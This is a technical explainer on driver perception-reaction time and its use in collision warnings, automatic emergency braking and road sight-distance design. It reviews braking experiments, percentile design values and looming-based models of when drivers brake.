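# Driver perception-reaction time in collision warning and automatic braking

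## What perception-reaction time is and why a warning system needs it

Perception-reaction time is the time from the appearance of a hazard to the driver's first braking or steering input. Road engineers use it to decide how far ahead a driver must be able to see, and designers of collision warnings use it to decide how early a car must alert its driver. They often assume it is about two seconds. The car keeps its speed during that time, so on a main road it travels about 50 m before it begins to slow.

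One example illustrates most of the basic ideas. A car travelling at 90 km/h (25 m/s) on a dry, level road comes out of a bend 200 m from a broken-down van in its lane. The driver is looking at the navigation screen. The car has forward collision warning (FCW), which alerts the driver to an imminent collision ahead but does not brake the car. When the car is 120 m from the van, the system sounds a tone. The driver looks up, brakes, and stops 15 m short of the van.

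### From seeing to braking

*Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a US National Academies handbook for people who investigate crash sites, divides the reaction into four stages. In detection, the driver notices that something is in the lane. In identification, the driver recognizes it as a stationary van and a hazard. In the decision stage, the driver chooses whether to brake, steer or do nothing. The last stage is the response, which for a driver who brakes begins with the foot transfer, the movement of the foot from the accelerator to the brake pedal.

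*Driver Reaction Time*, by Marc Green, adds a step between identification and decision. After recognizing a van, the driver must consider it together with the car's own speed and distance to realize that a collision is coming. On an ordinary road, this step can take the longest. Drivers often see vans ahead, nearly all of them moving, and motion straight towards or away from an observer is much harder to judge than motion across the field of view. A driver may therefore mistake a stationary van for a slow one at first. The handbook warns that the four stages do not always go smoothly, because the first identification can be wrong.

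Moving the foot to the brake takes a few tenths of a second by Green's estimate, a small part of the total. A driver who steers instead skips this step, and Green reports that steering responses come 0.15 to 0.3 seconds sooner than braking responses because the hands are normally already on the wheel.

The driver's reaction time ends when the foot reaches the pedal, but the car has not yet begun to slow. The pedal has to travel and the brakes have to build up force. Green allows 0.3 seconds for this in an emergency and adds that recent data point to a longer interval. At 25 m/s, a 0.3-second delay adds 7.5 m to the stopping distance if the brakes do nothing during that time. If they work at half strength on average, which Green considers the better assumption, it adds about 3.7 m. The delay comes from the vehicle, so a computer that applies the brakes is also subject to it, but the computer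 saves the time the driver needs to notice, decide and move a foot.

### When the clock starts and stops

A reaction time is an interval between two events, and researchers do not all choose the same two. Suppose that in the case of the van the tone sounds 3.2 seconds after the van comes into view. The driver notices the van 0.2 seconds later, releases the accelerator 0.9 seconds after that, touches the brake pedal after another 0.3 seconds, and the car begins to slow 0.3 seconds later still. This one event then yields nine different "reaction times", in seconds:

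| Clock starts when | Accelerator released | Brake pedal touched | Car slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| the van is visible | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| the warning sounds | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| the driver notices the van | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Most of the difficulty in measuring perception-reaction time comes from choosing when to start the clock. If the van had been moving and then braked in full view, an experimenter could also have started the clock when its brake lights came on.

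Official definitions differ in just this way. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) measure the interval from when the object becomes visible to an action such as the first contact with the brake pedal. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) publishes the standard US road design manual, known as the Green Book. Its 1994 edition, *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets*, measures the interval from the instant the driver "recognizes" the hazard to the instant the driver applies the brakes. But about a page earlier, in defining stopping distance, it requires only that the driver has "sighted" the object. The difference may be slight for a driver who is watching the road, but it is more than three seconds for the driver in the example.

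Studies also define the terms differently. The medical survey *Osteoarthritis of the knee or hip significantly impairs driving ability (cross-sectional survey)* has a table of Green's components that uses "reaction time" only for the mental part. It calls foot transfer and pedal travel "movement time", and the sum of everything, including brake engagement, "total brake response time". Anyone who uses a number from one study in another calculation has to check which of these times it represents.

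In some situations, such as when the car ahead slows gradually, no single instant marks the start of the hazard. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) takes this objection furthest, arguing that the "hazard onset" in rear-end situations is defined by the researcher and that braking is better understood as a fairly quick response to visual cues that build up later. A warning tone does have a definite onset, so the time from tone to brake pedal is the natural interval for a warning designer to use, although the driver may already have been reacting to the road when the tone sounded.

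### From a time to a distance

The distance a car needs in order to stop before a stationary object is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration, taken as constant. The first term is the distance covered at full speed while the driver reacts. The second is the braking distance. With v = 25 m/s, t = 2 s and a = 5 m/s², which is firm braking but well within what a car can do on a dry road, the driver covers 50 m reacting and 62.5 m braking, 112.5 m in all. Adding 7.5 m for the brakes to engage gives 120 m, the distance at which the tone sounded. The driver in the example took 1.4 seconds from tone to pedal instead of the 2 seconds allowed, and the 0.6 seconds saved are the 15 m left over at the end.

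A warning system does not brake, so its designer can prevent the collision only by choosing when to issue the alert, which requires an assumption about how long the driver will take to react. If the designer allows 2 seconds and the driver needs 2.5, the driver will need 12.5 m more road than is available and, at the same braking rate, will hit the van at about 40 km/h.

The reaction distance is proportional to speed, while the braking distance is proportional to speed squared. With the same two-second reaction time and the same deceleration, the reaction distance is therefore 59% of the stopping distance at 50 km/h, 44% at 90 km/h and 36% at 130 km/h.

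Green's warning that a reaction time means little without a deceleration also follows from the formula. Ignoring the brake delay, a driver who has 112.5 m to stop and reacts in 1.5 seconds must brake at about 4.2 m/s². A driver who takes 3 seconds must brake at 8.3 m/s², which is close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road. Harder braking can make up for a later reaction, and Green observes that drivers often trade one for the other, but a designer can't count on every driver braking as hard as the car allows.

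Engineers usually describe such situations in seconds and use two measures that are easy to confuse. Time-to-collision (TTC) is the gap to the object ahead divided by the closing speed, so it is the time left if neither changes speed. Time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's own speed. For a stationary van they come to the same thing: 8 seconds when it comes into view and 4.8 seconds when the tone sounds. (The braking alone then takes 5 seconds. There is no contradiction, because TTC assumes that the car does not slow down.)

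Headway and time to collision (TTC) can differ in moving traffic. If two cars travel at 25 m/s with 50 m between them, the headway is 2 seconds, but TTC has no finite value because the gap is not closing. If the leading car is instead travelling at 15 m/s with the same gap, the headway is still 2 seconds and TTC is 5 seconds. Headway measures how exposed the follower would be if the leader braked, while TTC measures how soon the cars will collide if neither changes speed. When both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances are equal, so the follower avoids a crash only if the headway is at least as long as the time between the leader braking and the follower's brakes taking hold.

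### Warning, emergency braking and automated driving

A car that only warns the driver does not begin to slow until the driver has gone through every stage of reacting.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes by itself when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked, or not hard enough. The US safety standard for these systems, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, gives those two failures as the reason for requiring them. The driver's reaction time does not delay automatic braking, but it matters for judging when the driver has run out of time. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s needs 39 m to stop, plus at most 7.5 m for the brakes to engage. With 47 m left, the system can still just stop the car, while a driver just beginning a two-second reaction will hit the van before touching the pedal. Warnings are therefore useful earlier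 in the approach and automatic braking later. The US rule adopted in May 2024 requires both on all new light vehicles, according to a later notice, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, so the only delay before it brakes for a hazard is its own sensing and computing time. Human reaction time still matters because regulators and developers may ask whether the system avoids the collisions that a competent driver would avoid, which requires a figure for that driver's reaction time. It also matters because some of these systems hand the driving back to a person, who needs time to take over.

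The usual scale for classifying such systems comes from the engineering body SAE, and its current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car supports steering or speed, and at Level 2 it supports both, but at either level the person supervises continually. From Level 3 upwards the system drives. A Level 3 system drives under defined conditions, and a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. A Level 4 system also drives under defined conditions but does not need a person to take over. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a human could.

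SAE gives FCW and AEB no automation level because they only alert the driver or intervene briefly, which leaves the driver's role unchanged. A Level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but the person in it is still the driver, so their reaction time still matters. From Level 3 up, SAE treats avoiding crashes as part of the automated system's function.

### Where the fixed figure came from

Designing around one fixed reaction time came from road building. A hill crest or a bend can hide a stopped vehicle, so engineers have to shape the road to let a driver see the vehicle from at least the stopping distance away. They call this the stopping sight distance and calculate it with the formula above. The model was formalized in 1940, according to *New Stopping Sight Distance Model for Use in Highway Geometric Design* (Koppa, Fambro and Fitzpatrick, 2000). US practice sets t at 2.5 seconds, and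 the Texas design manual, for example, puts this number directly in the formula (TxDOT, *Sight Distance*). With the Green Book's recommended gentle deceleration of 3.4 m/s², a road designed for 90 km/h needs about 154 m of clear view, about 40 m more than the distance calculated for the van before adding brake delay.

The 2.5-second figure is a design value, not an average. AASHTO explained in 1994 that such a value should cover nearly all drivers under most highway conditions, and that 2.5 seconds had been enough for about 90% of the drivers in one study. It also acknowledged that 2.5 seconds was too short for the most complex situations. For those, a later edition of the AASHTO manual allows from 3.0 seconds (for a stop on a rural road) to 9.1 seconds (for a stop on an urban road) before the manoeuvre begins. The National Academies guidelines caution against treating 2.5 seconds as "a fixed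 human attribute".

The number may now come down to 2.2 seconds. *Acceleration, Deceleration, and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Gates and colleagues, 2024) contains draft changes for the next Green Book, and *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) presents the proposed value. Like the current number, it is meant to cover 90% of drivers, but it is based on drivers recorded in real crashes and near-crashes. Together with a slightly higher deceleration, it would shorten the required sight distance on a 60 mph road from 570 to 525 feet (174 to 160 m), which would make roads cheaper to build.

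A reaction-time margin that suits road design may not suit a collision warning. Allowing for a longer reaction time adds to the cost of earthworks once, when the road is built, and drivers hardly notice the extra sight distance. In a car, designing the warning for a reaction time of 2.5 seconds instead of 2 makes it sound 12.5 m earlier every time the driver approaches a hazard at 90 km/h, even when the driver has already seen the hazard and is about to brake.

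## How long drivers take to brake

Researchers measuring how quickly drivers brake for a surprise can surprise each driver only once, because anyone who has met one planted obstacle will watch for the next. Most of the experiments therefore have only a few dozen drivers each. In most of them, the average driver touched the brake 1 to 1.5 seconds after the hazard appeared. The figure of about two seconds reflects the slower drivers.

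### Experiments with planted obstacles

In 1986 Olson and Sivak timed 64 drivers who came over a hill and found an obstacle in their lane. Green, in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*, describes the procedure. The drivers, 49 of them aged 18 to 40 and 15 aged 50 to 84, knew only that they were taking part in a study of driving. They drove at 43 to 50 km/h on a quiet rural road in daylight, with an experimenter in the back seat, and reached the crest after 10 to 15 minutes. A block of foam 91 cm long lay about 46 m ahead, 3.3 to 3.8 seconds away at their speed. The median time to the brake pedal was about 1.1 seconds. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of the drivers had reacted, was about 1.6 seconds. (Green also quotes it as 1.8 seconds, but the abstract of the original paper has 1.6.)

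Olson and Sivak wanted to measure from the moment the driver noticed the block. An observer can't see that moment, so the researchers took each driver over the route again and asked where the block had first come into view. Their times therefore exclude any period when the block was in sight but unnoticed. Green lists other reasons why the times may be short: the block lay exactly where a driver coming over a crest looks, the light was good, the road was empty, and people in an experiment are alert. Olson accepted that the drivers may have been more alert than most.

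In *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers* (1993), Lerner tried to get closer to ordinary driving by having people drive their own cars in the belief that they were rating the quality of the road. As they drove at about 64 km/h along a straight, closed stretch of dual carriageway, a large yellow crash barrel rolled out from behind some brush 61 m ahead, which left 3.4 seconds to collision. Chains stopped the barrel at the shoulder, but it seemed to the driver to be heading into the road. The full account is in the Federal Highway Administration's *Older Driver Perception-Reaction Time for Intersection Sight Distance and Object Detection*.

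Equipment failures, bad weather and stray traffic left only 116 of the 253 participants with a valid run. Of those 116, 101 reacted visibly, but 42 of them only steered. The researchers could time the braking of 56 drivers. The mean time was 1.51 seconds, the 85th percentile 1.91 and the slowest 2.54. These times include only drivers who chose to brake, and that choice seems to depend on small things, since 75% of drivers braked under one version of the procedure and 38% under another that the researchers had tried to make look the same.

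*Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, by Fambro and colleagues in the late 1990s, combines four coordinated braking studies on closed courses and open roads. The mean response time to an unexpected object was about 1.1 seconds and the 95th percentile was 2.0 seconds, so the researchers concluded that most drivers can respond within two seconds. Savolainen and colleagues list a mean of 1.14 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.20 seconds for this work. A normal distribution with those values has its 95th percentile at about 1.5 seconds, below the reported 2.0 seconds. Either some drivers were much slower than the rest, or the researchers allowed for the uncertainty of estimating a high percentile from few people.

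All these drivers knew they were being studied. Savolainen and colleagues also list three studies from the 1980s that timed 3,062 drivers without their knowledge. Those drivers were responding to signals, such as a traffic light turning yellow, rather than obstacles. Their average times, 1.2 to 1.3 seconds, were similar to those in the obstacle experiments, but the slowest 5% took at least 2.35 to 2.5 seconds.

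### Familiar hazards in a simulator

Simulators let researchers test hazards that would be too dangerous on a road. *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (Coley, Wesley and colleagues, 2008) compared four trials at TRL, a British transport research laboratory, in a simulator made from a real car body surrounded by screens. Some evidence suggests that simulator results carry over to real cars. In an experiment by McGehee and colleagues, which the paper cites, drivers began to steer away from a car at a junction after 1.64 seconds in a simulator and 1.67 seconds on a test track, although the times to release the accelerator differed by about 0.3 seconds.

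Drivers responded fastest when a pedestrian or car emerged into their path, with a mean of 0.85 seconds, less than in any of the experiments with planted obstacles. They had often been watching the pedestrian or car already. In 24% of the encounters they braked before it entered the road, and the researchers left those cases out. When a car ahead braked hard, the mean rose to 1.30 seconds, perhaps because brake lights look the same whether the driver ahead is stopping or only touching the pedal. In another trial, a car hit the support of a motorway gantry, which partly collapsed 150 or 200 m ahead. Probably no driver had met this situation before, and the mean was 1.53 seconds.

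Drivers responded most slowly in a situation much like the broken-down van at the start of this report. An unlit black car stood against the kerb on a gentle bend, and drivers could first see it from 203 m away. The 23 who braked took 3.52 seconds on average and travelled 108 m before doing so. They had room to stop, and could also steer round the car because the oncoming lane was empty.

The table compares the results, in seconds. The upper percentiles for the foam block, the barrel and the signals come from Savolainen and colleagues.

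| Event | Timed responses | Mean | 85th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam block over a crest, drivers aged 18–40 | 49 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 1.60 |
| Foam block over a crest, drivers aged 50–84 | 15 | 1.06 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Barrel rolling towards the road | 56 | 1.51 | 1.91 | 2.20 |
| Unexpected object, four studies | – | 1.1 | – | 2.0 |
| Signals, drivers unaware of the study | 3,062 | 1.21–1.30 | 1.78–1.90 | 2.35–2.50 |
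| Simulator: pedestrian or car emerging | 61 | 0.85 | 1.02 | – |
| Simulator: car ahead braking hard | 18 | 1.30 | 2.01 | – |
| Simulator: collapsing gantry | 20 | 1.53 | 1.84 | – |
| Simulator: stationary car 203 m ahead | 23 | 3.52 | 4.79 | – |

### Green's three estimates and Summala's objection

In 2000 Marc Green pooled many data sets on braking times and concluded that expectation affects reaction time more than anything else, changing it by a factor of two. Drivers who know when and where a signal will come can detect it and move a foot to the brake in 0.70 to 0.75 seconds. For a common but unexpected signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, Green's estimate is 1.25 seconds. For a real surprise, such as an object moving suddenly into the driver's path, it is about 1.5 seconds.

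Individual experiments are consistent with all of these estimates. Olson and Sivak's younger drivers averaged 0.72 seconds when they knew an obstacle was coming, drivers responding to signals averaged 1.2 to 1.3 seconds, and those who encountered the barrel averaged 1.51 seconds.

Heikki Summala, a Finnish traffic psychologist, agreed that no single braking time fits every situation, but objected that Green's three figures took too little account of urgency. Drivers who are close to the stop line when the light turns yellow have a median below 1.0 second, compared with Green's 1.25 seconds. Summala also argued that when an obstacle appears about 4 seconds ahead, unalerted drivers on real roads brake after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average, depending on the site, rather than Green's 1.5 seconds.

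The foam block fits Summala's range but the barrel does not, even though both appeared 3 to 4 seconds ahead, so time-to-collision cannot be the whole explanation. Green suggests that the hazard's position also matters. The foam block lay straight ahead, whereas drivers have to turn their eyes to a hazard at the side of the road, which takes about a third of a second in good light. The barrel also left room to steer, and the drivers who swerved most took about a quarter of a second longer to brake than the others. Some of them later told the researchers that they had felt little danger.

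Green has since moved towards Summala's position, and now writes on his website, Visual Expert, that a standard reaction time "cannot and does not exist". *Let's Get Real* calls urgency perhaps the most powerful influence that could speed up a response. It cites a car-following study in which the mean response time fell from 3.01 to 1.35 seconds as the gap shortened and the car ahead braked harder. But Green does not think more urgency always speeds up the response. A driver who finds a lorry across the whole road, with a ditch on one side and oncoming traffic on the other, may hesitate for a long time or never respond.

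### Where the time goes

An instrumented car can record when the driver releases the accelerator and touches the brake, but not when the driver recognizes a hazard or decides to stop. Researchers have to infer those stages from other experiments.

McGee, Hooper and colleagues (1983), in *Highway Design and Operations Standards Affected By Driver Characteristics*, compiled estimates of how long drivers take to perceive an object. When the object is 20 degrees to one side, half of drivers take up to 0.24 seconds to start moving their eyes. The movement takes about 0.09 seconds, focusing on the object another 0.2, and recognizing it about 0.4. Perception therefore takes roughly 0.9 seconds for an object at the side and 0.6 for one straight ahead. The data are limited (the 0.24-second figure comes from three people), and a newer experiment suggests that perception can be faster. People given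 a single glance at the road needed only 0.39 to 0.60 seconds to detect a hazard and react to it, according to MIT News.

The decision can take almost no time or longer than everything else together. McGee and colleagues cite 85th percentiles for unexpected situations that run from zero, when there is nothing to weigh up, to 1.0 second for one item of information, 1.6 for two and 2.6 for three. For an object in the lane they assumed at most one second. Coley and colleagues refer to Hick's law, which gives the decision time as

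T = b·log₂(n + 1)

where n is the number of choices and b is a constant found by experiment. By this formula a driver who can brake, steer left or steer right needs twice as long to decide as one who can only brake. The law comes from simple laboratory tasks, so it is better evidence that choices cost time than of how much they cost on a road.

The time drivers take to move their foot to the brake varies less. In a simulator experiment that Coley and colleagues cite, drivers who expected the car ahead to brake had a perception-reaction time of 0.35 to 0.43 seconds, which apparently excludes the foot movement. If so, Green's total of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for expected signals leaves about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for moving the foot.

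In TRL's two trials with free choice of response, the time drivers took to release the accelerator differed much more between trials than the time they then took to brake. On average, drivers released the accelerator 0.63 seconds after the car hit the gantry support in one trial, and 3.13 seconds after the stationary car came into view in the other. The average gap between releasing the accelerator and braking was about 0.9 seconds in the gantry trial and 0.4 in the other. Since the stationary car was visible from the start, much of the 2.5-second difference in release times is probably the time drivers took to realize that the car was not moving and to decide that they had to act.

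The longer gap in the gantry trial also shows that the stages overlap. Moving a foot between pedals takes less than 0.9 seconds, so many drivers presumably lifted off the accelerator immediately and decided whether to brake while the car coasted.

### Designing for slower drivers

Allowing only for the mean reaction time would give nearly half of drivers too little time. In the barrel experiment, 26 of the 56 drivers took 1.5 seconds or longer to brake. Designers instead choose an upper percentile, often the 85th, 90th or 95th, because a driver who is slower than assumed may hit the obstacle, while a faster one stops with some road to spare. They don't go much higher because of the drawbacks of earlier warnings.

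The mean is also a poor guide to how slow the slower drivers are. When the car ahead braked hard in the TRL simulator, the median was 0.99 seconds. The 15th percentile was only 0.19 seconds below that, but the 85th was 1.02 seconds above it. Reaction times have a lower limit not far below the typical driver's time, but no similar upper limit. Upper percentiles are also uncertain in small samples. With 56 drivers, the 95th percentile depends on the slowest three or so.

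A common mistake is to take the 85th percentile of each stage and add them up. Suppose that noticing a hazard and responding to it each take 0.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, and that both times are normally distributed and independent. The 85th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.036 standard deviations above its mean, so it is 0.707 seconds for each stage, and the two add to 1.41 seconds. But when stages are independent, it is their variances that add, not their standard deviations. The standard deviation of the total is

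σ = √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283 s

and the 85th percentile of the total is 1.0 + 1.036 × 0.283 = 1.29 seconds. The 1.41 seconds is really the 93rd percentile. Adding the two values assumes that a driver who is slow to notice is equally slow to respond, but most slow noticers respond at an ordinary speed. With more stages the error grows. For four equal, independent stages, the margin above the mean comes out twice as large as it should.

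The size of the error depends on the correlation between the two stages. With a correlation of 0.5, the correct value is 1.36 seconds, and with a perfect correlation, adding gives the right answer. The correlation can also be negative, which makes the error larger. The Federal Highway Administration report estimates from Olson and Sivak's graphs that older drivers moved their foot from the accelerator to the brake 0.1 to 0.2 seconds faster than younger drivers. Their total times were about the same, so they must have been slower to release the accelerator.

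McGee and colleagues added up the times for their stages, and the totals are far above any measured with a real obstacle. At the 85th percentile, the stage times add up to 3.2 seconds, compared with 1.91 seconds for the barrel. Adding percentiles explains only part of the difference, because the medians add up to 2.3 seconds, compared with 1.44 seconds for the barrel, and adding medians usually introduces little error.

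Double counting probably causes much of the rest. For the last stage, McGee and colleagues used an experiment by Johansson and Rumar, which they believed was the basis of the 2.5-second road-design value. Drivers in that experiment braked when they heard a horn, so the measured time already includes perceiving a signal. The "surprise" values were mostly calculated, by multiplying the values for 321 drivers who were expecting the horn by 1.35. McGee and colleagues warned that their totals were not a reliable distribution, partly because drivers can carry out several stages at once, and said that timing the whole reaction was a better method.

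### Age, distraction, fatigue and darkness

Older drivers were no slower on average in either of the main experiments that compared age groups. In the barrel experiment, the 85th percentile time was 1.97 seconds for drivers aged 20 to 40 and 1.72 seconds for those over 70. Ten of the 14 younger drivers braked within 1.43 seconds, compared with only 40% of the older drivers, but the other four younger drivers took 1.93 seconds or more. The groups were too small to establish whether age affects braking time. Olson and Sivak's older group had only 15 people, some in their fifties, and Green suspects that older people who volunteer for driving experiments are fitter than most.

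Age has more effect on how quickly drivers notice a hazard. In the single-glance experiment, younger drivers detected hazards nearly twice as fast as older ones. *The hazard perception ability of older drivers* (2008) tested 118 people aged 65 and over with videos and found that responses slowed with age. Contrast sensitivity and useful field of view (the area a person can take in without moving their eyes) accounted for the slowing. *Effects of driver age and experience in abrupt-onset hazards* (2015) concludes that other parts of the response can mask this decline in detection. For example, Olson and Sivak's older drivers moved their feet faster, which would mask it.

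The difference between older and younger drivers is clearer in complicated scenes. Coley and colleagues describe a simulator study of junctions in which drivers aged 65 to 83 took 1.44 seconds to respond to a pedestrian, compared with 0.97 seconds for drivers aged 19 to 22. When another car ran a red light, a third of the older group never released the accelerator.

The classic experiments leave out distraction almost entirely, which *Evaluating Relationships between Perception-Reaction Times, Emergency Deceleration Rates, and Crash Outcomes* calls a weakness of the mid-1990s experiments behind US road-design guidance. Savolainen and colleagues list one analysis of ordinary driving in which the mean time was 1.58 seconds for undistracted drivers and 2.11 seconds for distracted ones. A cluttered street can also slow a driver who is paying attention. Green cites a study in which parked vehicles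 nearly doubled the time drivers took to respond to a pedestrian who suddenly appeared.

There are few useful numbers on fatigue. TRL's fourth trial had people drive for an hour after lunch and flash their headlights whenever a red bar appeared. They took 1.12 seconds on average, but they knew what to expect, and the trial had no rested group. Green notes that people typically start to get worse at detecting things within half an hour of starting a monotonous task, whereas Olson and Sivak's drivers encountered the foam block after 15 minutes at most.

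Darkness mainly affects when a driver can first see a hazard, which is when perception-reaction time starts. A pedestrian in dark clothes may stand in the driver's line of sight for several seconds before the headlights make them visible, and nobody can say exactly when that happens. Once the driver has seen the hazard, according to Coley and colleagues, the reaction time will in many cases be the same as by day. Green thinks drivers take longer when they are unsure what they are seeing, but knows of almost no measurements of this effect. Green has seen expert opinions that add a fixed half second or second for darkness, but that figure is therefore mostly guesswork.

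### What two seconds covers

At least 95% of drivers braked for the foam block in less than two seconds, and in the studies by Fambro and colleagues the 95th percentile was two seconds. Between 85% and 95% of drivers braked within two seconds for the barrel and for signals on public roads, and about 85% did so for the braking car in the simulator. For the stationary car 203 m ahead, the 15th percentile was 2.17 seconds, so fewer than 15% of the drivers who braked did so within two seconds.

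The two-second figure is an upper percentile for alert, undistracted drivers who meet a clear hazard, mostly in daylight and near enough to need a prompt response, and who choose to brake. It does not allow for time spent looking at a navigation screen. The obstacle experiments also had no warning tone, so a designer who uses two seconds in a collision warning is assuming that drivers respond to a tone about as quickly as to the sight of the hazard.

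## Why reaction time depends on how fast the danger grows

Researchers who use a foam block or a rolling barrel as the hazard can start timing at a definite moment, but many real emergencies have no such moment. Suppose a driver is following another car towards a junction and the lead car's brake lights come on. The driver expected this and does nothing. Two seconds later the lead car is braking much harder than usual, and a second after that the gap is closing fast. The hazard could have begun at any of these points.

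The effect of how fast the danger grows is a more serious objection to a fixed reaction time than the differences between drivers. An upper percentile can allow for slow drivers, but if reaction time depends mainly on how the situation develops, a percentile measured in one situation may be wrong for another.

### How a driver sees a gap closing

Drivers cannot measure the distance or speed of the car ahead, but they can see its image grow. This growth is called looming. An object of width w at distance d fills an angle θ at the eye, and if the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at a rate θ̇:

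θ = 2·arctan(w/2d) ≈ w/d

θ̇ ≈ w·v/d²

Dividing the growth rate by the angle gives a quantity that researchers call inverse tau:

τ⁻¹ = θ̇/θ ≈ v/d

The width cancels out, so inverse tau is approximately 1 divided by the time-to-collision, and a driver can sense it without knowing how large the other vehicle is. For a car 1.8 m wide and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the values are:

| Distance | Angle θ | Growth rate θ̇ | Inverse tau | TTC |
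|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.030 rad (1.7°) | 0.005 rad/s | 0.17 per second | 6 s |
| 20 m | 0.090 rad (5.2°) | 0.045 rad/s | 0.50 per second | 2 s |

When the distance shrinks to a third, the image is three times as large but grows nine times as fast. Looming is therefore weak for most of an approach and increases steeply near the end.

This may explain much of the slow reaction to the stationary car in the TRL simulator. Those drivers covered 108 m in 3.52 seconds, so they were travelling at about 31 m/s. If the car was 1.8 m wide, its image was growing at only 0.0014 rad/s when it came into view 203 m away. People expecting an object to loom can typically detect a growth rate of about 0.003 rad/s, according to *A farewell to brake reaction times*. The image reached that rate about 2.2 seconds after the car came into view, and the drivers braked on average 1.3 seconds later, which is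 an ordinary reaction time.

### Braking in real crashes and near-crashes

*A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula and colleagues) analysed recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. Most of the recordings came from a US project in which 3,147 people drove instrumented cars in their daily lives, and the rest came from commercial fleets of cars, trucks and buses in the US and Africa. A near-crash was an event that demanded a rapid manoeuvre, such as braking harder than 0.5 g (about 5 m/s²). Video showed where the driver was looking and how wide the vehicle ahead appeared, so the researchers could calculate looming.

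They described each driver's braking with three straight lines. The car's acceleration stays at a₀ until time t_B, changes at a steady rate j_B, and then stays at a final level a₁. A computer tried combinations of these four values and kept the one that came closest to the recording. The fit was good enough to use in 282 of the 301 events. The start of braking, t_B, is estimated from the car's motion, so it includes any delay in the brakes.

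Brake lights explained little of when drivers began braking. In 174 of 264 events, the brake lights of the vehicle ahead stayed either on or off throughout the driver's last look at the road, so the driver never saw them come on. In the other 90, most drivers began braking more than a second after the lights came on, and some began five or six seconds after.

Looming was a much better guide. The threshold was an inverse tau of about 0.2 per second, or a TTC of about 5 seconds. In 122 events, the driver was watching the road when inverse tau passed this level. Of these drivers, 20 had already begun braking, 80 began within the next second, and 22 took longer.

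In another 142 events, the driver was looking away at that point and looked back later. All but one began braking within a second of looking back, after 0.42 seconds on average. In cars, the delay was shorter when the situation was more urgent. An average of 0.42 seconds leaves hardly any time to move a foot and build up brake force. The researchers suggest that some drivers noticed the looming from the corner of an eye and started to react before they looked up. These drivers had the shortest reaction times but also the least room to brake, because they had missed the early part of the approach.

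Drivers with more time left before impact took longer to brake, and their times varied more. The researchers therefore expressed the start of braking as a fraction of the time available:

α = (t_B − t₀.₂)/(t_C − t₀.₂)

Here t₀.₂ is when the driver first sees an inverse tau of at least 0.2 per second, and t_C is when the car would hit the vehicle ahead without braking. A driver with an α of 0.2 brakes after 1 second if 5 seconds are available and after 0.4 seconds if only 2 are. When the researchers used this fraction, most of the dependence on urgency disappeared. They fitted a normal distribution to α for drivers who had been watching and a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, for drivers who looked back late.

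Urgency also affected how quickly drivers pressed the pedal. The fitted relation is

j_B = k·τ_B⁻¹

where τ_B⁻¹ is inverse tau at the start of braking and k is a factor that varies between drivers. With the same k, a driver who starts at twice the inverse tau builds up deceleration twice as fast. The final deceleration was greater in more urgent near-crashes but not in more urgent crashes, presumably because the driver or the car had already reached a limit.

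The data contain only crashes and near-crashes, so drivers who braked early and gently are missing. This could explain why few drivers braked below the threshold, but not why so many braked just after it. The researchers also used their distribution for drivers who were watching the road to predict the average reaction times in four simulator studies, which included every driver. The predictions accounted for 73% of the variation, but were tested on only four averages.

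It is less clear that drivers use inverse tau as their cue, because a threshold of 0.02 rad/s on the growth rate itself fitted the crash data almost as well. When a driver approaches the broken-down van in the first section at 25 m/s, inverse tau reaches 0.2 per second at 125 m, but if the van is 1.8 m wide, the growth rate does not reach 0.02 rad/s until 47 m.

### Evidence accumulation

A threshold describes when drivers brake on average, but it does not explain why some drivers who were watching braked much earlier than others, or why drivers who looked up after the threshold reacted faster in more urgent situations. Evidence accumulation, an idea from laboratory psychology, is one explanation for both. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply it to traffic.

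At each moment the driver receives some evidence that braking is necessary, and the brain adds it to a running total. When the total reaches a boundary, the driver responds. The standard equation for the change in the total D over a short time dt is

dD = v·dt + σ·dW

where v is the strength of the evidence at that moment (not speed, as in the earlier formulas) and σ·dW is random noise. Processes outside the decision, such as moving the foot, add further time. In most laboratory tasks v is constant, but in traffic it changes as the situation develops.

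A simplified calculation shows why urgency matters. Suppose that inverse tau is the only evidence, there is no noise, and the boundary is 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration). If a driver looks up T seconds before a collision and the closing speed is constant, the total after t seconds is ln(T/(T − t)). It reaches the boundary at

t = T·(1 − e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.26·T

The decision takes 1.3 seconds when 5 seconds are left before the collision and 0.5 seconds when 2 are left. That is about a quarter of the available time in both cases, which is the pattern α describes. A fixed threshold followed by a fixed delay would give the same decision time in both cases, because inverse tau is already at least 0.2 per second when the driver looks up.

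Noise accounts for the differences in spread. While looming is weak, random fluctuations greatly affect when the total reaches the boundary, so drivers who are watching from early on brake at widely different times. Strong looming outweighs the noise, so braking times vary less.

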